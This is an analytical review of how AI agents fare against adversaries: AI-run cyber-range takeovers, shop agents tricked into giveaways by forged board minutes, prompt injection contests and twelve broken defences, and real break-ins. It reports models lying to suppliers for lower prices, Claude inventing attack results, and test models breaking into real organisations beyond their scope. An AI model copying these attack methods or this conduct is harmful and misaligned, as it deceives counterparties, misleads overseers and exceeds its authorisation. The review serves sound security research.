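AISI tests the attacking side with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts the following month.

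By July the best models were finishing 6 or 7 times out of 10, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI. The Chinese model Kimi K3 finished once in 10 attempts. Its maker was about to publish its weights, which would let anyone run it.

These networks are much easier targets than one defended by a blue team. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the end, which the model has to find, so it never faces a network that might be secure. A model that had to stay unnoticed would presumably need to work more slowly and try fewer things.

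AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models took over the range in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public shouldn't get the same performance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

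The best models improved very quickly at attack, going in eight months from sometimes taking over a weakly protected network to reliably taking over a hardened one. AISI said in the spring that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, but its published results don't appear to include a test of models against live defenders.

### Adding defenders to the same networks

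In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on several other simulated networks, first alone and then against a defending agent. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either another copy of it or alias2-mini, a smaller security model. The defender had full knowledge of the network and its passwords, while the attacker had to explore the network itself. In the company and military exercises, listed last in the table, the defender also had a 30-minute head start.

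| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | None | None |
| Large, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | None | None |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines in 4.2 hours | 6 of 13 in 12.2 hours | 11 of 13 in 4.8 hours |
| Military exercise | All 15 machines in about 48 hours | None in 6.9 hours | None in 4.7 hours |

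The perfect defences in the first two rows came from a defending agent that controlled every machine. An agent that could protect only one machine made little difference. On the 30-machine network, the successful defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable, which would also have shut out customers and staff. This didn't hurt their results because the test counted only captured flags, but it would have been disastrous in the collegiate contest.

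Defending these two networks also can't have been very demanding, because alias2-mini did it as well as Opus 4.6, even though it captured no flags as an attacker on any network in the same set.

The company exercise was harder. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker needed three times as long but still gained control of the accounts for the whole network. The defender had changed the passwords but left the monitoring system, which had recorded the new ones, poorly protected. alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes instead of two hours, but then locked itself out of its own machine and could do nothing for the rest of the exercise.

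Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the Opus 4.6 defender with cutting the number of captured machines from 11 to 6. But the 11 comes from the attacker's better session of the two without a defender. In the other, the attacker also captured only 6, after some machines crashed. The longer time is better evidence that the defender helped, though it too rests on one defended session.

The military exercise's results favour defence, and the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker and blocked it within 48 minutes. But the comparison is uneven, because the attacker had about 48 hours across several sessions without a defender and less than seven hours with one. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker captured three machines. It captured none in a slightly longer session against alias2-mini, even though that defender had put most of its protections in the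 wrong places. The researchers attribute that result mainly to strong passwords and other protections already on the network, but the same protections were in place when the attacker captured three machines. With so few sessions, luck could explain the difference.

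## Agents that trade and negotiate with people

Most people who ask a shopkeeper for a discount or an odd product are honest, so the shopkeeper can't treat them all as enemies, as a network defender can with intruders. No rules limit what customers may say, and someone who fails to cheat the shop can come back with a different story.

### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat system. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, the AI testing company that restocked the shelves. It was told to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

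The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to supply sensitive items or instructions for making harmful substances, but it bargained very badly. Staff talked it into issuing many discount codes, and many other customers then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

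The shop's balance fell most sharply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. A joking request had started a craze for the cubes, and the agent quoted prices without looking up the cost. That was at least as much a pricing mistake as a successful trick by the customers. The agent also made mistakes that no opponent caused. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* puts the total loss at about $200 of the initial $1,000.

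### More tools, more rules and a supervisor

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (December 2025) describes the next phase, in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent got software to track customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. A second agent designed merchandise, and a third, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on requests for lenient treatment of customers.

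The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss, even as it expanded to New York and London. It still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items. After the supervisor arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half.

However, the supervisor probably deserves little of the credit. It rejected more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of a sale. Anthropic suggests the shop may have become profitable despite the supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. The company counts the compulsory price and delivery checks among the most effective changes.

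Discounts may also have fallen partly because customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. They moved on to other tricks. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". The agent announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's human overseers had to reverse the decision. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them about a 1958 US ban on such contracts, which many human shopkeepers would also have missed.

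### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In late 2025, Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal attack both versions of the shop over three weeks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. To Vima carries the newspaper's account.

The first version, running on Sonnet 3.7, enforced its rules strictly until nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a temporary free-for-all. Another journalist cited a made-up company rule and demanded that it stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought and gave away the live fish and the PlayStation mentioned at the start, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. (A PlayStation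 5 costs far more than $80, so a person presumably approved the purchase.)

After a week, the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the supervisor, took over and rejected price cuts for a while. Then Long sent it a forged document stating that the business existed partly to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newsroom, along with fake board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's powers and all for-profit sales. The supervisor discussed this with the shopkeeper, then accepted it, and everything was free again.

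The newsroom test is the most direct comparison of the two versions because the same people attacked both. Both ended up charging nothing, but the journalists had a week's practice before they tested the second version, so the result may understate how much it had improved. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that the agent lost track of its goals as its conversation history grew. Anthropic also told the newspaper that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions the company sells.

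No human shopkeeper faced the same tricks. Forged documents fool people too, though a human manager would probably have called a board member before giving away the stock. A checkout that blocked any price below cost would have prevented both giveaways, even if the agents were fooled.

### Strange stories as bargaining tactics

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft tested odd forms of persuasion on a much larger scale. They had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about a dozen bargaining tactics, roughly 30,000 in all. GPT-5 then used the tactics as it tried to buy coffee beans from another model. The seller had ten beans and valued them at $4 each, while the buyer had $30 and valued them at $8 each, so any price between $4 and $8 left both better off. The researchers counted any sale below $4 a bean as a loss for the seller.

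One buyer cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that supposedly capped the price at $2 a bean. Another used an article about neural networks to claim that its payment software was mathematically incapable of paying more than $3. Not every tactic came with a bad offer. In one published example, a buyer warned of rising seas and offered $5, which the seller would be right to accept.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Huang and colleagues report that sellers resisted familiar tactics, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, but accepted the same low prices when they came with a strange story. They don't give a loss rate for the familiar tactics, so readers can't tell how big the difference was.

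As a control, they ran 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5 with no special tactics, and none ended in a loss. If the true rate of losses had been 0.5%, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%, so the tactics almost certainly made GPT-5 do worse. That doesn't show that the strangeness was responsible, because a buyer told to use a tactic may also make lower offers. The researchers report no such control for Qwen3-4B, which might also sell at a loss to ordinary buyers.

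They also describe the tactics as working reliably, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 1 in 200 against GPT-5. Both could be true if a few of the stories work nearly every time and most never do, but the published results don't show how often a successful story works when it is tried again.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the strange stories work because every stage of safety training depends on human judgement. The text that models learn from reflects what fools people, human raters decide what looks like a threat, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. A story that would fool no person rarely appears in the training text, the ratings or the tests, so a model has no learned response to it and goes along with it because it was trained to help.

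The explanation is plausible, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis and their experiment didn't test it. No people played the seller, so the claim that a person would dismiss these stories is a reasonable guess. A proper test would give the same stories to human sellers and check whether the oddest ones work better on models and worse on people.

The newsroom giveaways, which they cite as an example, don't fit the explanation well. An invented company rule and forged board minutes are appeals to authority, a standard way to deceive people and one the coffee sellers supposedly resisted. Even the "Geneva Coffee Convention" is a false appeal to the law.

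The coffee market is a cut-down version of Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's earlier simulated market. In tests of that original market, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. But Sonnet 4.5 was also the model that accepted the forged minutes in the newsroom, so a model that ignores planted commands can still believe a customer's lies. In Microsoft's later tests of agent networks, even GPT-5 struggled, and single malicious messages spread through more than 100 agents.

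### Prices when agents bargain with each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then the agents haggled on Slack without human help. In the market whose deals were honored, they agreed on 186 sales of items including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, for a total of just over $4,000.

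The company also ran three parallel markets whose deals didn't count. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, or by the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they may be somewhat overstated, since they come only from completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

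Opus seems to have gained partly by starting higher. It opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku opened at $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35. The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, and those represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

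Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling or, after adjusting for the owner's asking price, on what it earned. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

Project Deal suggests that a more capable model bargains better, at least compared with a much smaller one from the same company. But it was a friendly market among colleagues, and nobody tried to trick the agents. It also had no group of employees who haggled for themselves, so it can't show whether either model bargains better than a person.

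### Agents that get the better of others

A model that is easy to cheat when it sells can still be good at cheating others when it buys. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had already refused. The new supplier matched the invented price.

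Lying wasn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, and Andon Labs says it never lied. The suppliers were simulated. A real wholesaler might ask for an invoice or stop dealing with a customer caught inventing prices.

Agents have also made money from real customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes Mona, an agent that ran a café and sold one customer 300 free-coffee codes for $952, or about $3.17 each. A startup paid Mona another $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. Both deals look sensible, but a human manager might have got more money.

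### Newer models or better rules?

Anthropic changed both the model and the rules in Project Vend, so we can't tell which caused the improvement. Vending-Bench 2 compares models better because each gets the same task. The table shows average balances at the end of the simulated year.

| Model line | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Opus 5: $11,182 | Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
| GPT Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
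| Grok | Grok 4.3: $35 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

Newer models usually run the simulated business much better, though Opus 5.5 is an exception. In a version of the test with rival machines, Opus 5 joined or proposed price-fixing in every game, while Opus 5.5 refused to take part. That refusal can't explain Opus 5.5's lower balance in the table, which comes from runs without rivals. A high balance is weak evidence that a model could withstand 70 journalists, since the simulation doesn't include customers like them.

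Current models still lose money running real businesses, even when nobody is trying to trick them. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses. All 15 lost money over 77 hours, though few new businesses make a profit that quickly. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and that the rules banned contacting strangers to seek sales. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of about $203 each. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses sold nothing and had the smallest average loss, $89.

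Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that a Claude-run shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 after about five months. The shop had few customers, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Losses like these come from poor products and high costs, so they shouldn't count as evidence that AI is weak against adversaries.

Anthropic could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the rules by running four shops, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new rules, and paying testers for whatever they extract. A fifth shop with a human manager would show how much of the loss is specific to AI. The testers would need to be new to each shop, because Long had spent a week learning how the agent behaved before presenting the forged minutes.

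## Prompt injection attacks on agents

The journalists emptied the newsroom vending machine by talking to the agent that ran it. An attacker can also reach an agent indirectly, by leaving text in an email or on a web page that the agent will read while working for someone else.

### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent's tools have fetched, such as web pages, emails and files. Software adds markers between these parts, and developers train the model to prioritize instructions in some parts over others. But neither the markers nor this training guarantees that the model will treat a sentence from a web page as information rather than an instruction.

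The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web form, such as the surname box, and a badly written website passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no such separation between instructions and other text, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'".

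Prompt injection is direct when the user is the attacker and indirect when someone else hides instructions in material the AI reads. Suppose a library's AI assistant has instructions to discuss only books. A visitor who tells it to write a poem about cheese is attacking it directly. The attack is indirect if a reviewer hides the same request in a book review and an honest visitor asks the assistant to summarize the review. That visitor is a victim of the attack and may never notice that anything went wrong.

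### Two public contests

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a contest that covered both kinds of attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, for a share of $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one, the contestant had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and contestants repeatedly got every model to misbehave in all 44 jobs.

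Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks (a session could apparently include several attempts). When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. Contestants chose which kind of attack to try, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is large.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. One attack per scenario made models fail in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten made most models fail in nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. A single template, with small changes, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

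Dziemian and colleagues ran the successor, the contest described at the start, with 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize pool. Its success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% are not directly comparable with the earlier 27.1%, because they count individual attempts rather than sessions. In nearly every scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done, so the rates exclude many harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate.

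Claude Opus 4.5 withstood the attacks in most of the successor contest's scenarios and was probably more robust than the models in the first contest. However, it faced only 12,000 attempts, compared with an average of about 82,000 per model in the first contest, and attackers were still succeeding against it at a fairly steady rate.

In both contests, attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and replayed them on the other models. The attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who finds an attack that works on the most robust model can therefore expect it to work on many less robust ones, and a company gains little protection by switching models.

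Gray Swan has continued the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on the software that companies use to run their agents.

### Twelve published defences

Researchers have proposed many defences against these attacks, and most did very well in their creators' own tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to break 12 defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content out of a model.

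Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their creators had typically tested them against a fixed list of old attacks, or an automated attacker that wasn't designed with the defence in mind. Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers that improved their attempts based on how the defended system responded. The table shows results for eight of the defences.

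| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | – | Over 90% |
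| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The remaining four defences did no better. Attackers got past StruQ and Data Sentinel, two more prompt injection defences, in every case tested. They beat the two jailbreak defences in 98% and 100% of cases.

Training on known attacks left MetaSecAlign open to new ones, as it had with KataGo. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers had the same problem, and that the only method that gave them meaningful protection was to generate new attacks during training.

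More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants as a group succeeded every time, while an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time. A scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it, so the result doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program.

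The study deliberately put no tight limit on the attackers' computing power, and the program that attacked the detectors had access to their confidence scores. The results therefore show that determined attackers can break these defences, but not what resources they would need or how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

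### Attack rates in 2026

Developers now publish more detailed figures, including how success rates rise with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be about 99%, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others.

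Results also depend heavily on the agent's job. The table combines figures from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with those from its later article on Opus 4.8. "Safeguards" are protections that the developer adds around the model.

| Model and job | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% | – |
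| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.0% | 2.1% |

The newer model looks worse at coding, but it was tested against an attack program that adapts, so the test may have been harder. Success rates from different system cards can't show a trend unless the tests match.

The best matched comparison is between Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, on the same Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. In Anthropic's own browser software, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser was about 31% before safeguards, apparently in the same scenarios, but the safeguards rather than the model may explain some of the fall.

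Mythos 5.1, released in September, was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. However, Anthropic found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The forged board minutes in the newsroom were one such claim.

In OpenAI's tests, as in the 2025 contest, indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, or failure rates of about 0.01% and 2.9%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern for the previous generation.

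Outside attackers still get past agents' defenses. Anthropic commissioned a firm to test the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming agent. The firm ran 72 fixed scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 runs ended in a successful attack. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The commissioned test couldn't reveal attacks outside its fixed scenarios.

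### Do more capable models resist better?

Capability alone seems to make agents only a little more robust. Science scores were weakly linked to robustness in both contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that GPT-4.5, a much larger and more capable model than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack rates.

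Letting a model reason for longer before it acts doesn't reliably help either. In the 2025 contest, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but barely affected o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks against Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

Newer models from the same developer usually do better. The replayed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and against Gemini 3 Pro only 16% of the time. But developers train newer models specifically to resist injection, so greater capability may not be the reason. Gray Swan also gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on its own models, so a better score on a Gray Swan benchmark could partly reflect familiarity with the contest's attacks.

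Attackers have improved too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude's browser extension. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, which has an interest in finding such problems, reports that the company's attacks worked on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

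These results show that attackers can still succeed, but not whether success takes more effort than it did a year ago. The recurring contests could measure that if the organisers kept one old model in every round. If the newest model took more attempts to beat than the old one, and that gap grew each round, defences would be improving.

### Can anyone solve it completely?

The NCSC thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. The Record quotes the agency calling it a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. The agency recommends thinking of a language model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program with legitimate powers that can be tricked into using them for somebody else. It advises organisations to manage the risk through careful design and operation, which may mean not using a model for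 some jobs.

OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its Atlas browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But OpenAI is more optimistic about reducing the harm. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes its claim that finding attacks early and responding quickly can "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". The company looks for attacks with an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

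The two positions are compatible. The NCSC argues that if a model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions, nobody can guarantee that it will never confuse them. This doesn't imply any particular failure rate. Human clerks have no such boundary either, since forged and real memos reach them by the same route, yet most clerks ignore most forgeries. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Claude models is consistent with both positions.

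Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. A 2% chance of emptying a bank account is unacceptable, particularly if the attacker can try again.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone won't be enough. They recommend designs that restrict an agent's powers and prevent outside text from determining what the agent does next. Such designs are based on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and are meant to make that harmless.

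An ordinary agent that pays household bills reads the plumber's invoice and then decides what to do, so an instruction planted in the invoice can make it send money anywhere. In a safer design, the agent makes a fixed plan from the user's request alone: find the plumber's latest invoice, read the amount and pay it. A separate model with no access to the bank reads the invoice and can return only a number. Conventional software then checks that the number is below a limit and sends the money to an account the user has already approved. An attacker who completely fools the model reading the invoice can change the amount, up to the limit, but can't redirect the payment or make the agent open the user's email.

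The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all try to make the model ignore an attack or to detect the attack in time. None of them restricts the agent's powers, so their failure isn't evidence against that approach.

This also makes the agent less useful. If the plumber really has changed banks, the bill-paying agent can't act on the letter that says so, and the user has to approve the new account. The problem is harder for a programming agent, because its users often want it to read a stranger's bug report and decide for itself what to do. The NCSC's post mentions one proposed solution that its own author admitted would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

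## Break-ins at real organisations

Some language models have broken into real companies, even though agents running some of the same models still follow instructions that strangers plant in their email. These break-ins are the strongest evidence against the idea that AI lags whenever it has an opponent, because the companies wanted to keep every intruder out, whereas capture-the-flag puzzles are meant to be solved. How much the break-ins show depends on how much people helped the agents and how many other attempts failed.

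### A spying campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state and reports that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

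People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its results. The estimate apparently leaves out building the software that split the operation into tasks for Claude.

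Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operation down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic attributes these errors to hallucination, and they would have been a problem even without an opponent.

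Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators also had to deceive it by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences. The lie worked, even though Claude was able to get past several organisations' defences in the same operation.

Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the campaign. The company spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. Its report doesn't say whether any of them had already noticed.

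Some outside experts doubted this account. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that independent researchers had found agents relatively ineffective at automating attacks. That objection may have been fair in 2025, but it is much weaker now that the best models can take over a hardened test network without human help.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

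In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, attacked Anthropic under its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find and report flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral's agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages. The agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic used but had not written.

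Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or the models. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours do not include those failed attempts.

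Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). This break-in is a better test of attacking skill than one that nobody notices, because the defenders were watching and reacted. But they reacted only after the agents had got in, and no published account describes the agents adapting to the response.

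In its report, Cathedral describes the break-in as a wake-up call for every American company, but Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the bug bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting.

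Cathedral profits from alarming results and Anthropic has an interest in reassuring ones, so the most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of Cognition, another AI company. He reviewed the findings at the newspaper's request and said the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, connecting outside software to internal systems creates risks for companies in general, but Anthropic could have managed them better.

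It is unclear how much Cathedral's staff steered the agents. No human team is known to have attacked the same systems under the same conditions, so there is no way to tell whether 12 hours is fast.

### Claude Mythos and classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency.

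A US official later gave a more cautious account, reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The National Security Agency and Anthropic declined to comment.

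The difference matters because another safeguard may stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw. But the official did not rule out that the model exploited the flaws later, so Warner could be right about the break-ins and wrong only about how long they took. In these statements, neither Warner nor the official said how much access the model had at the start or whether anyone was trying to stop it.

The Next Web (2026) describes the classified test as a demonstration of speed, not evidence that the government suffered a breach. The test therefore supports the view that AI can find flaws in important systems very quickly, but it is weak evidence that AI can beat the people who defend them.

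### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "significant security incident", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The models were working on hacking exercises and had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. Nobody had instructed them to attack these organisations, and most of the time they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

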